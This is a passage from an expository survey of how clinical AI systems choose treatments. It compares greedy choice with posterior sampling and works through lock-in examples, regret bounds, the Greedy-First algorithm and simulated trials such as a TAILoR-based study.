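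The dispute continues. The biostatistician Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) reply that equipoise doesn't require opinion to be split 50/50, because if 40% of experts favour a treatment and may prescribe it to their own patients, it is hard to see why a trial may not assign it with some probability.

This is a convincing defence of many trials, but it doesn't transfer easily to a clinical AI. London interprets the randomisation odds as the chance of meeting a doctor from each camp in an idealised health system. He explicitly rejects reading them as one decision-maker's beliefs, which he says would make adaptive randomisation ethically untenable. In a clinical AI that uses posterior sampling, though, the 0.356 is the output of a single model. London's argument could justify giving B if a reasonable minority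 of clinicians would recommend it for this patient, but the posterior can't establish that. Somebody would have to check before adding B to the system's options.

### Consent and ordinary care

*The ethics of clinical trials* accepts that participants' consent covers the loss of individualised treatment, but regards the chance of getting an inferior treatment as a separate problem that is harder to dismiss. The usual answer to that problem is equipoise, so even trials don't rely on consent alone. A patient in ordinary care hasn't given such consent, and would naturally assume that the recommended treatment is the one that looks best for them. A system that sometimes recommends a different treatment would at least have to tell them so.

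The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, separates medical practice, which serves the individual patient, from research, which aims at general knowledge. Berry considers this outdated and argues that a trial can do both. His argument is strongest for rare diseases. Tay–Sachs affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, so there is no large population of later patients whose benefit could justify giving some children a treatment that looks worse. He proposes giving each new therapy to all available patients until the death rate shows that it is no better than standard care.

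Manski would extend randomisation to ordinary care, at least in centralised systems such as Britain's National Health Service. He doubts that individual doctors would agree to randomise outside trials, and suggests that guidelines might instead allow more variation between doctors. Doctors already disagree, so a patient's treatment depends partly on whom they see. A greedy system used in every hospital would remove this variation by giving all similar patients A, and if B were better, they would all miss out on it.

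## When does greedy choice get stuck on a worse treatment?

Greedy choice never gives a patient the treatment that looks worse, so a good treatment with poor early results by chance may never be given to enough patients to correct the estimate. If the system then stays with the worse treatment forever, it is locked in. A misspecified model can cause lock-in, but it can also happen when the model is correct and every patient got the best treatment on the evidence at the time.

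### An unlucky start

Suppose A cures 50% of patients and B cures 70%. The system starts with flat priors and tries each treatment once. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the patient on A recovers and the patient on B does not. A's posterior is then Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3, and B's is Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3.

The next patient gets A. B's mean now stays at 1/3, because only another patient on B could change it. After s more recoveries and f more failures on A, greedy choice still prefers A as long as

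(2 + s) / (3 + s + f) > 1/3, which simplifies to f − 2s < 3

We can treat f − 2s as a score that starts at 0. Each failure on A adds 1 and each recovery subtracts 2.

| Next patients on A | A's posterior | A's mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| failure | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 1 |
| failure, failure | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | 2 |
| failure, failure, recovery | Beta(3,3) | 0.50 | 0 |
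| failure, failure, failure | Beta(2,4) | 0.33 | 3 |

B gets another chance only if the score reaches 3, where the two means are equal. To find how likely this is, let q be the probability that the score ever rises one step above its present level. Half the time, the next patient on A fails to recover and the score rises at once. Otherwise it drops by 2 and has to climb three steps, each with probability q. So

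q = 1/2 + q³/2

This equation's solutions between 0 and 1 are 0.618 and 1. The right one is 0.618, because the score falls by half a point per patient on average and can drift down forever. Reaching 3 takes three such steps, so its probability is 0.618³, or about 0.24. More than half of that comes from A failing three times in a row at the start, which has probability 1/8, so if B doesn't get its second chance early, it probably never will.

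The other 76% of these runs never try B again. Since the unlucky start has probability 0.15, this path alone leaves about 11% of all runs stuck on the worse treatment. Each later patient in those runs is 20 percentage points less likely to recover than with B. Averaged over all runs, about 23 recoveries are lost per thousand patients, so regret grows linearly with the number of patients.

Posterior sampling would give B to the next patient with probability 1/6. (If A's recovery rate is a, B's is higher with probability (1 − a)², and averaging this over A's posterior gives 1/6.) The probability falls if A keeps doing well, but it never reaches zero.

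The flat prior gives B some protection against being abandoned for good. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the classic version of this example, in which the greedy rule compares raw success rates. B's rate is then 0 out of 1, and A's always stays above zero because A has already had a success. The rule therefore never tries B again in any of the unlucky 15% of runs.

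### Old treatments against new ones

Lock-in is much more likely when a new treatment competes with an established one. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 patients recovered on A and one of two on B. Suppose again that the true rates are 0.6 and 0.7. B's mean stays at 0.5 while greedy choice gives only A. For A's mean to fall that far, future failures on A would have to outnumber future recoveries by 20. By the same reasoning as before, each of those 20 steps has a probability of 2/3. The chance of this ever happening is therefore (2/3)^20, or about 3 in 10,000, so greedy choice will almost certainly never give B again.

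B's record isn't unusual. A drug that cures 70% of patients will cure at most one of the first two 51% of the time. A greedy system therefore has about an even chance of permanently missing the better drug from this starting point.

Trying B on more patients first would reduce the risk. With 20 initial patients, a drug that cures 70% of patients still cures 11 or fewer about 11% of the time. B's estimated cure rate would then be at most 0.545, and A's would probably stay above that. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), which studies people who each pick what looks best after seeing everyone else's results, derives the first general bounds on how often greedy choice fails. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, later proofs show that such failures still have a substantial probability even with many initial samples, and that they also affect Bayesian versions of greedy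 choice.

The problem isn't limited to the true rates chosen for these examples, because it remains when performance is averaged over a prior, as a Bayesian would measure it. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that if the true rates of two treatments are drawn from a prior, greedy choice still has a fixed positive probability of failing to explore the better one, and so a fixed average loss per patient.

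### Decoys

In these examples, results on A give no information about B. In other cases they often do, for instance when the two drugs are related or when a model links their effects. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when such links keep greedy choice from getting stuck on a worse treatment.

They start from a list of candidate explanations, each of which gives an expected benefit for every treatment. One candidate is the truth. A decoy is another candidate that meets two conditions:

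- the treatment that is best under the decoy is not the best one in truth
- the decoy and the truth agree on the expected benefit of that treatment

Suppose the true cure rates are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. The hypothesis "0.5 for A and 0.3 for B" is a decoy, because it makes A look best and predicts the same cure rate for A as the truth does. A greedy system that acts on the decoy gives everyone A, and about half of them are cured, as the decoy predicts, so no number of results on A can reveal the mistake.

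A problem is self-identifiable if it has no decoys, meaning that knowing the exact benefit of any inferior treatment is enough to tell that it is inferior. Slivkins and colleagues mention the case of two treatments whose success rates add up to a known value. If the rates must sum to 1.2 and A's is 0.5, then B's must be 0.7, so A is inferior. It is hard to think of a medical reason why two cure rates should have a known sum, but the example shows how closely the treatments' success rates must be linked.

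Their main theorem covers both cases. If the problem is self-identifiable, the regret of greedy choice grows at most logarithmically with the number of patients, so the average loss per patient goes to zero. If there is a decoy, greedy choice has some positive probability of giving every patient the decoy's treatment forever, and its expected regret grows linearly with the number of patients.

The proof that a decoy can trap the system relies on two events. First, the early results on all the other treatments look the way the decoy predicts. Second, the average result on the decoy's treatment stays close to its true value from then on, which is likely over a long series of patients. While both hold, the decoy fits the data better than any other candidate, so the system keeps acting on it. The two events concern different patients and are therefore independent, so the probability of both is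 the product of their probabilities, which is positive. The 11% in the first example is also a product of this kind. B fails with probability 0.3, A starts with a success and keeps its mean high enough with probability 0.38, and the product is 0.11.

The theorem assumes that the truth is among the candidates, so greedy choice can get stuck even when the model isn't misspecified. It also assumes a finite list of candidates, though a partial version of the result covers infinite lists, and some warm-up data from patients treated before greedy choice takes over. The guarantee of success holds for any amount of warm-up data. "Failure" means that greedy choice fails for some amount of warm-up data, and the main proof of failure assumes exactly one patient per treatment.

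The theorem's greedy rule is also the plug-in kind, which acts on the single best-fitting candidate. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the averaging kind fails too if the prior leaves every combination of success rates reasonably possible.

How much this should worry a hospital depends on the probability of the trap, which Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge may be very small. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on that probability. The bound shrinks exponentially as the candidates get closer together, and it is practically zero for candidates that differ by a few percentage points. The theorem shows which problems carry the risk, but estimating the size of the risk requires a calculation like those above or a simulation.

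Success under self-identifiability isn't much of an argument for greedy choice either, because any algorithm succeeds in such a problem if it avoids treatments that offer neither new information nor a benefit on present evidence.

### When differences between patients do the exploring

So far, all the patients have been alike. If they differ, A may look better for some and B for others. A greedy system then keeps learning about both treatments while giving each patient the one that looks better for them.

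Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this can be enough. In their model, a patient has a list of numerical features X, and the expected benefit of a treatment is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights β for each treatment. The system estimates the weights from past patients and recommends whichever treatment has the higher predicted benefit. The key condition is covariate diversity. There must be a number λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

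λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀

In the formula, u can be read as the system's current estimate of the difference between the two treatments' weights. The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} is 1 for patients for whom the first treatment looks at least as good as the second, and 0 for everyone else. The expectation E[…] measures how much those patients' features vary, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the variation in the direction where they vary least. The condition therefore requires that each treatment look best for a varied group of patients, whatever the current estimate.

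The condition holds for a single feature x spread evenly between −1 and 1. Greedy choice gives the treatment with the larger estimated weight to patients with positive x and the other treatment to patients with negative x. Each group contributes 1/6 to the average of x², so λ₀ is 1/6. If x instead runs from 1 to 2, the treatment with the larger estimated weight looks better for every patient, so no one gets the other treatment and the condition fails.

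If there are two treatments, and the condition and some standard technical assumptions hold, the regret of greedy choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients. Going from a thousand patients to a million then roughly doubles the bound, whereas linear growth would multiply it by a thousand. No algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth in this setting, so greedy choice is "rate-optimal". The proof first shows that each treatment always gets at least a fixed fraction of patients, and then that these patients are varied enough to estimate all the weights accurately. The bound still depends heavily on how varied they are, since halving λ₀ roughly quadruples its main term.

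In medicine, the weakness of covariate diversity is that it rules out an intercept, the part of the benefit that is the same for every patient. Most medical models have one. One drug may work better than another for every patient, with age or blood pressure changing only the size of the advantage. With an intercept in the model, an unlucky start can make B look worse for everyone, and greedy choice then assigns it no more patients. Covariate diversity excludes this possibility, and it also excludes the case where B really is better for everyone.

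Without the condition, or with more than two treatments, Bastani and colleagues can prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability. Their lower bound on that probability is higher with less noise in the outcomes, fewer treatments, more initial patients and bigger differences between good and bad treatments.

The linear model matters as much as the variety of patients, because it lets the system use results from young patients on B to predict how old patients would do on B. Under a much weaker assumption, that similar patients respond similarly to similar treatments, Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice has decoys in almost all cases. Even with a linear model, decoys can exist if the patients' features vary in too few directions.

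### Exploring only when greedy choice fails

A hospital usually can't tell in advance whether its patients are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy and explores only if a test shows that it has to:

1. Make greedy choices for the first t₀ patients.
2. After each later patient, take everyone who has received a given treatment and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of X Xᵀ over them. Do this for every treatment.
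3. If the result for any treatment is below λ₀t/4, where t is the number of patients so far, switch permanently to an algorithm that explores.

The test uses data on which patients received each treatment, but not their outcomes. When all patients are alike, the sum in step 2 is the number of patients on the treatment. With λ₀ set to 0.1, each treatment needs at least 2.5% of all patients. In the first lock-in example, B has had one patient. If t₀ is less than 41, B's share falls below this limit at the 41st patient, and the system starts exploring.

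Greedy-First achieves logarithmic regret without covariate diversity and with any number of treatments, under the milder assumptions that the exploring algorithm needs. The algorithm it switches to can be posterior sampling, though Bastani and colleagues use one that tries each treatment at set times. If there are two treatments and the patients are varied enough, Greedy-First most likely never switches. But it always switches eventually if some treatment is worse for every patient, because that treatment rightly stops getting patients. The test doesn't distinguish between a treatment that deserved to be dropped and one that was dropped through bad luck. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a person could decide at this point whether to explore the treatment or drop it, which seems sensible for a clinic. The designers also have to choose λ₀ and t₀, and if t₀ is too small, the system may start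 exploring needlessly.

*Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) describes another algorithm with the same aim. It detects favourable patient populations and acts mostly greedily in them.

Bastani and colleagues tested their algorithm, Greedy-First, in simulations with two treatments, three features and 10,000 patients, repeated 1,000 times with different true weights. They compared it with pure greedy choice, two versions of posterior sampling, an upper confidence bound method and the algorithm that explores at set times. When covariate diversity held, greedy choice had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First matched it because it never switched away from greedy choice. When they broke the condition by adding an intercept, greedy choice did very badly, with regret that grew linearly with the number of patients, and Greedy-First did best. Greedy-First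 switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs when the algorithms had the correct prior and in 139 when they didn't. Greedy choice was therefore doing well enough in most runs, but its regret was so high when it failed that its average was poor.

They also used four sets of health data, in which the "treatment" is a classification and a correct answer scores 1. On recordings of brain activity and of eye movements, greedy choice and Greedy-First did best. On recordings of babies' heartbeats before birth (cardiotocography), greedy choice got stuck and Greedy-First did best.

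The fourth dataset concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose differs widely between patients. The system had to choose a low, medium or high dose. Greedy choice had the lowest regret of the algorithms tested, even though it never gave anyone the high dose. Very few patients needed that dose, so ignoring them added less regret, over the length of the dataset, than learning who they were. A system can therefore have low average regret while treating a small group wrongly every time. Bastani and colleagues expect the other algorithms to overtake greedy choice with more patients, and say that it would do poorly if mistakes on high-dose patients counted for more. Those mistakes might well count for more in a real clinic, since too little warfarin can leave a patient unprotected against clots.

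### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) is the broadest test of greedy choice from this period. It used 533 datasets, mostly ordinary classification problems from an online collection that includes medical and gene-expression data. For each case, the algorithm received the features, picked a label and got feedback only on whether that label was right. An upper confidence bound method called RegCB did best overall, and greedy choice came a close second.

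The table shows greedy choice's net wins on 330 of the datasets, meaning the number where it did significantly better than a rival minus the number where it did significantly worse. The two columns differ only in how the software coded right and wrong answers as losses.

| Greedy choice against | Coded −1 and 0 | Coded 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 |
| Cover-NU, which explores by keeping several differing policies | +10 | −17 |
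| Approximate posterior sampling | +50 | +36 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +52 |

Changing the coding doesn't change the task, but it moved greedy choice from a close second place to well behind RegCB. Greedy choice led posterior sampling, but fell behind it when Bietti and colleagues tuned every method separately to each dataset, possibly because greedy choice has fewer settings to tune. The comparison also used a rough approximation of posterior sampling, built from a handful of models trained on randomly reweighted data.

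Bastani and colleagues say an early version of this study found that greedy choice outperformed a wide range of algorithms on more than 400 datasets, and they call this strong support for their theory. The final version claims only that greedy choice came a close second, and it warns that greedy choice can fail arbitrarily badly on problems that need deliberate exploration.

These tasks differ from medicine in ways that probably favour greedy choice. Of the 525 datasets with a single correct label per case, 404 have only two possible labels, so one is right exactly when the other is wrong, whereas two treatments can both work or both fail. Nearly all the tasks count every mistake equally, which leaves out the difference between a minor side effect and a death. Feedback is immediate, but a patient's outcome may take months. Bietti and colleagues say a key limitation is that their data don't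 change over time, as medical data would if antibiotic resistance were spreading.

They also found a drawback of greedy choice that regret doesn't measure. Researchers often want to use a system's records to estimate how patients would have done under a different rule, which requires the system to have sometimes made other choices at random. Records from greedy choice gave poor estimates, while those from epsilon-greedy, which did worse on the tasks, gave much better ones. A hospital that has only followed greedy recommendations would have trouble telling from its own records whether it was stuck on a worse treatment.

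## What is posterior sampling proved to achieve when the model is right?

If the model is well specified, posterior sampling avoids lock-in. Its average loss per patient goes to zero as patients accumulate, and several proofs give upper bounds on the total loss. These results guarantee much less for any one patient.

### Regret in exchange for information

Greedy choice also has some expected regret whenever another treatment might be better. In the earlier example, treatment A had 60 recoveries in 100 patients and treatment B had one in two patients. Averaged over the posterior, the better of the two has a recovery rate of 0.652. Greedy choice gives the next patient A, which has an expected recovery rate of 0.598, so its expected regret is 0.054. Posterior sampling gives B with probability 0.356, so its expected recovery rate is 0.563 and its expected regret is 0.088.

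The extra regret buys information about which treatment is better. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measure what is still unknown by entropy. If p_k is the probability that treatment k is best, the entropy is

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

This is zero when one treatment is certainly best, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K treatments are equally likely to be best. For A and B it is 0.651, close to the maximum of 0.693. Giving the next patient B would lower it by 0.065 on average, and giving them A would lower it by about 0.0001.

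Russo and Van Roy then define the information ratio, which is the square of the expected regret divided by the expected fall in entropy.

| For the next patient | Greedy choice | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.054 | 0.088 |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.0001 | 0.023 |
| Information ratio | 28 | 0.34 |

They prove that posterior sampling's ratio never exceeds K/2, which is 1 for two treatments. Greedy choice has no such limit, and its ratio was 28 in the earlier example.

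The proof relies on probability matching. Because posterior sampling picks treatment k with probability p_k, its expected regret is the sum over all treatments of

p_k × (expected benefit of k if we learned that k is best − expected benefit of k now)

If the difference in brackets is large for some treatment, its outcomes would look different were it the best one, so trying it on a patient gives evidence about whether it is. Posterior sampling tries it with the same probability p_k that appears in the regret. A large expected regret therefore comes with an expected gain in information about which treatment is best. The ½ in K/2 comes from a standard inequality relating differences in averages to information, and the K comes from adding up over the treatments.

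### The bound for 1,000 patients

The total fall in entropy can't exceed the entropy at the start. Each patient's expected regret is the square root of the information ratio times the expected fall in entropy. For a given total fall, these square roots add up to the most when the fall is spread evenly over the patients. With T patients, this gives

expected regret ≤ √(K/2 × H × T)

where H is the entropy before the first patient. For two equally likely treatments and 1,000 patients, the bound is √(1 × 0.693 × 1,000) = 26.3. Posterior sampling therefore causes at most about 26 avoidable failures per 1,000 patients, averaged over the prior. If both treatments have flat priors, a coin toss for each patient would cause 167.

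The constant depends on using natural logarithms. With base 2, the entropy would be 1 and the bound would be 31.6, which is valid but looser than necessary. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many treatments, that their effects stay fixed, and that the system receives each outcome before the next patient arrives. The best and worst possible outcomes must differ by at most 1 in utility. If a recovery scores 1 and a death −10, the range is 11, so the bound rises to about 290 units of utility.

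The same formula gives very different numbers for other problems with 1,000 patients:

| Problem | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Two treatments, equally likely to be best | 26 |
| Two treatments, one with a 90% chance of being best | 18 |
| Ten unrelated treatments, equally likely to be best | 107 |
| Two treatments, ten types of patient learned about separately | 83 |
| 100 unrelated drug combinations | 480 |
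| 100 combinations whose benefits depend linearly on three features | 83 |

The row with ten patient types uses an extension from *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026). The factor K/2 stays the same, but the entropy can be as high as the number of patient types times ln K, because the best treatment may differ for every type. For the linear model in the last row, Russo and Van Roy replace K, the number of treatments, with the number of features in the factor K/2, because a result on one combination is also evidence about the others.

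*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) extends the method to problems with infinitely many options, such as choosing a dose that can take any value. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) extends it to a wider class of probability-matching rules.

No rule can do much better in general. Russo and Van Roy cite a proof by Bubeck and Liu that, for any number of patients, there is some prior under which every rule has a regret of at least √(KT)/20. With two treatments and 1,000 patients, this lower bound is only 2.2, far below the upper bound proved for posterior sampling.

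Treatments that unfold over several steps, such as adjusting fluids hour by hour in sepsis, need a different proof. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, prove a regret bound that also grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is larger than the best possible one by a factor equal to the number of steps per patient. But the proof covers a modified algorithm with deliberately wide posteriors. If a treatment has ten steps, each scoring at most 1, a patient's total score can't exceed 10, yet the algorithm starts with a standard deviation of about 250 for that total. Bringing it down to 1 takes about 64,000 patients on the same treatment in the same state, so few hospitals could use the guarantee.

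### Guarantees for a fixed truth

The 26 avoidable failures are an average over all the treatment effects the prior allows, weighted by their prior probability, but only one set of effects is true for the patients being treated. If the prior gave that set a probability of 5%, its expected regret could in principle be as high as 26/0.05, or 520, without breaking the bound.

Other proofs fix the truth and ask how posterior sampling does against it. They cover simple bandits, in which results on one treatment carry no information about another, and they assume a particular uninformative prior. Under these conditions, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of patients, at the slowest rate that Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 to be possible for any rule that does well whatever the truth. For two treatments that either work or don't, the leading term is

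regret ≈ (q − p) / d × ln T, with d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where q is the better recovery rate and p the worse one. The quantity d measures how easily outcomes reveal the difference between them.

In the first lock-in example, A cured 50% of patients and B cured 70%. Here d is 0.087, so the leading term is 2.3 × ln T, or 16 lost recoveries for a thousand patients and 32 for a million. Greedy choice lost about 23 recoveries per thousand patients on average through one unlucky start alone, or 23,000 for a million.

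The logarithmic formula describes the long run and can be useless for smaller numbers of patients. If the true recovery rates are 0.69 and 0.70, the formula gives about 290 lost recoveries for a thousand patients, although giving all of them the worse treatment would lose only 10. Russo and Van Roy also report a bound by Agrawal and Goyal that holds for any fixed rates and any number of patients, if outcomes are binary and the priors are flat. For K treatments and T patients, this bound grows in proportion to √(K T ln T).

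### What the guarantees leave out

The bounds are very loose for a single patient. With A and B as they stand now, the bound on the next patient's expected regret is 0.81 recoveries. The bounds are also loose for a trial of 20 patients. With two flat priors, the bound is 3.7 lost recoveries, while tossing a coin for each patient would lose 3.3. The bound is lower than the loss from coin-tossing only in trials of at least 25 patients.

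Expected lost recoveries also differ when one treatment already has a long record. If everyone gets A from now on, the expected regret is 0.054 per patient. The bound on posterior sampling's total regret falls below the total expected regret from giving everyone A only after about 227 patients. Posterior sampling may have lower regret than A sooner, but this proof doesn't show it.

Average regret can also be low even if a few runs go very badly. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that algorithms optimised for expected regret have regret distributions with the very heavy tail of a truncated Cauchy distribution. Up to the cut-off, regret ten times as large is still about a tenth as likely. Posterior sampling achieves the optimal growth rate in simple bandits, so it probably has this problem too. For upper confidence bound methods, Fan and Glynn find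 that more exploration makes extreme regret rarer but raises the average.

None of these results limits the risk of severe harm. Posterior sampling gave treatment D, whose posterior mean death rate was 4.5%, to 27 patients in 100. Every bound above permits this, because deaths affect regret only through the score assigned to them. Harms without a score don't affect it at all, so a system whose scores left out the disabilities caused by the preventive operation could recommend the operation to everyone and have zero regret.

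### Exploring too much with the right model

Posterior sampling ignores how many patients are left. It gives B with probability 0.356 whether the next patient is the last or the first of a million. In their tutorial, Russo and colleagues warn that it can do badly when time is short compared with the number of options. Suppose there are 50 untested drugs with flat priors, and the first patient recovers on one of them. That drug's expected recovery rate is now 2/3, against 1/2 for the rest. Posterior sampling gives it to the second patient with probability 2/51, or about 4%, because at least one of the other 49 is very likely to be better. If only 20 patients will ever have the disease, most of them will be treated as part of a search that ends before anyone benefits from it. Russo and colleagues point to a variant called satisficing Thompson sampling, which looks for a treatment that is good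 enough and so explores less.

Delayed outcomes cause a similar waste. If 100 patients arrive before the first results come in, posterior sampling gives B to about 36 of them, although the first ten might have been enough to show whether to keep using B. A planner would take the pending results into account before giving B to more patients.

Posterior sampling sometimes assigns a treatment that looks worse and is also less informative. Suppose a new drug, E, has cured its first two patients. With a flat prior, its expected recovery rate is 0.75. We also know less about E than about A, so E is the better choice both for the patient and for learning. Posterior sampling still gives A to 22% of patients, which lowers each one's expected chance of recovery by 0.15. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) explains that posterior sampling explores when it is uncertain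 which treatment is better, even if treating the patient well doesn't conflict with learning.

Posterior sampling can also miss a less harmful way to get information. Suppose a new infection responds to exactly one of ten antibiotics, and nobody knows which. Posterior sampling tries them one after another, with an average of 4.5 failures before finding the right one. A laboratory test on the first patient would identify the drug at once, but the delay in treating that patient would be as bad as losing half a recovery. If "test first" is added as an eleventh option, posterior sampling will never choose it, because under every hypothesis, giving the effective antibiotic immediately is better for that patient. Russo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, with an action that never earns the highest reward but reveals which action does.

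### The exact Bayes-optimal plan

The exact plan explicitly includes the value of information in each choice. It is computed backwards from the last patient, who gets the greedy choice. For each earlier patient, it picks the treatment with the highest sum of expected benefit to that patient and expected benefit to all later patients, assuming the system learns from the outcome and continues optimally. If the model is right, no other rule does better on average over the prior, so every upper bound on posterior sampling's Bayesian regret also holds for this plan.

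The calculation for A and B is short if we treat A's recovery rate as known to be 0.598, which is a nearly justified assumption given its 100 patients. With six or fewer patients left, the exact plan gives everyone A. With seven or more left, it gives the next patient B. When exactly seven are left, the other six get A if that patient doesn't recover, and the plan continues with B for the time being if they do. Posterior sampling therefore explores too much near the end and, in this example, too little before that.

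An ordinary computer can calculate the exact plan for 100 patients, because the posterior depends only on how many patients did and didn't recover on each treatment. For 20 patients, this reduces the trillion possible sequences to 10,626 combinations of counts. For 100 patients, there are about 4.6 million combinations. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, calls it a myth that only small cases of this problem can be solved exactly. Patient features, slow outcomes and many related treatments quickly make the exact calculation infeasible, and posterior sampling is then much easier to run.

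Qu and colleagues look for a compromise between the two. Their policy minimises the sum of the squares of each patient's expected regret, which doesn't require knowing how many patients there will be. When one treatment's effect is known and the uncertain one looks worse, the policy gives the uncertain one with probability

average amount by which it beats the known one, counting zero when it doesn't / amount by which its mean falls short

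with a maximum of 1. For B this is 0.054/0.098, or about 55%, compared with 36% under posterior sampling. Drug E, whose mean is already higher than A's, would go to everyone.

In simulations with two treatments and flat priors, Qu and colleagues' policy had 30% less regret than posterior sampling after 20 patients. They achieved about 90% of that improvement with a simpler calculation, which optimised only the present choice and assumed posterior sampling for all later patients. Simply turning exploration up or down doesn't work as well. They prove that if the exploration term in their formula for posterior sampling is multiplied by any fixed number other than 1, then under some prior the rule commits fully to one treatment while the other may be better.

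Even an exact plan can settle permanently on the wrong treatment if it gives later patients less weight than earlier ones, as the Gittins index does. Qu and colleagues cite a 1974 proof by Rothschild that such a plan eventually settles on one treatment, and that with positive probability it is the wrong one. The plan stops exploring because the discounted benefit to later patients no longer outweighs the loss to the present one. If regret is measured with all patients weighted equally, it can grow linearly, as it does under greedy choice.

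## What have trials and digital health studies shown?

The proofs compare greedy choice and posterior sampling by average regret. Simulated trials also show how much results vary from one trial to the next, and the two rules differ far more in this variation than their averages suggest. Real studies provide less evidence for comparing the rules, because none of those described below ran both side by side.

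### A direct comparison in 10,000 simulated trials

*Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (Smith and Villar, 2017) simulated a trial with two treatments and 116 patients 10,000 times for each rule. It based the simulation on TAILoR, a real trial about insulin resistance in people with HIV. The outcome is a continuous measurement that averages 0.545 standard deviations higher on the better treatment, so a patient on that treatment has a 65% chance of doing better than a patient on the other.

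Their "current belief" rule is greedy choice. Their Thompson sampling is the tempered version with c = t/2n, so the results are not direct evidence about the untempered rule.

| Rule | Average share on the better treatment | Standard deviation between trials | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 5 points | 0.90 |
| Tempered posterior sampling | 73% | 10 points | 0.87 |
| Greedy choice | 76% | 40 points | 0.17 |
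| Greedy choice plus a random bonus | 89% | 17 points | 0.35 |
| Upper confidence bound | 87% | 10 points | 0.56 |
| Gittins index | 88% | 23 points | 0.24 |

Power is the probability that the trial detects the difference between the treatments. Smith and Villar set the test for each rule so that it would report a difference in about 5% of trials if the treatments did not differ.

Greedy choice did slightly better on average, putting 28 of the 116 patients on the worse treatment compared with 31 for posterior sampling, but its results varied widely between trials. The share of patients it gave the better treatment averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 43 points, which would require every trial to give the better treatment to everyone or to no one. These figures fit a mix in which 77% of trials give the better treatment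 to 98% of patients, and the other 23% give it to only 2%. In a trial of the second kind, the lock-in described earlier leaves about 114 of the 116 patients on the worse treatment. Under tempered posterior sampling, a trial with half its patients on the worse treatment is more than two standard deviations from the average.

A patient who joins at a random point therefore has about the same chance of getting the worse treatment under either rule (24% or 27%). Under greedy choice, these cases are concentrated in a minority of trials, where nearly every patient gets the worse treatment.

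### What happens to patients after the trial

The low power of greedy choice comes from the same imbalance. With 58 patients on each treatment, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.19, well below the true difference of 0.545. Splitting the patients 73% to 27% raises it only to 0.21. With 114 patients on one treatment and two on the other, it is 0.71, which is too large to distinguish the true difference from chance.

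If the better treatment is new, and doctors adopt it only if the trial detects the difference, the trial's method affects how many future patients get it. Of 10,000 patients treated after the trial, on average about 9,000 would get the better treatment if the trial used equal randomisation, 8,700 if it used tempered posterior sampling and 1,700 if it used greedy choice.

When we combine these losses with those inside the trial, greedy choice is worse than equal randomisation once there are more than about 42 later patients. It gives the better treatment to about 30 more patients during the trial, but lowers power by 0.73. Tempered posterior sampling gives the better treatment to 27 more patients during the trial and lowers power by less than 0.03, so it is better than equal randomisation until there are roughly 1,000 later patients. A common disease will have more later patients than that,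 which still favours equal randomisation unless the trial team makes the adaptive trial somewhat larger to recover the lost power.

If doctors skipped the conventional test and simply adopted whichever treatment was ahead at the end, they would pick the wrong one after nearly a quarter of the greedy trials, assuming the mix above is right. After equal randomisation, they would do so less than 1% of the time. This comparison avoids an objection that a Bayesian may raise to judging these rules by a conventional test. Smith and Villar cite a warning from Berry against forcing adaptive Bayesian trials into that framework.

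A little exploration is enough to improve on greedy choice for the patients in the trial, as the fourth row of the table shows. The rule in that row adds a random bonus to each treatment's posterior mean. The bonus averages 1/n, where n is the number of patients who have had that treatment. It soon becomes negligible for a treatment in regular use but stays sizeable for a rarely used one, which is eventually tried again. The average share of patients on the better treatment rose from 76% to 89%, and its standard deviation fell by more than half.

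### The Gittins index and yes/no outcomes

The Gittins index also did well for patients in the trial, but its power was only 0.24, and in about 5% of trials it dropped the better treatment early and favoured the worse one. When the two treatments were equally good, a standard test wrongly declared the new one superior in 11% of trials instead of 5%. This can happen because a treatment that starts badly may be dropped before its low average recovers, while the other treatment's average moves back towards its true value. Trial designers can correct for this by simulating the whole design in advance and requiring stronger evidence before declaring a winner.

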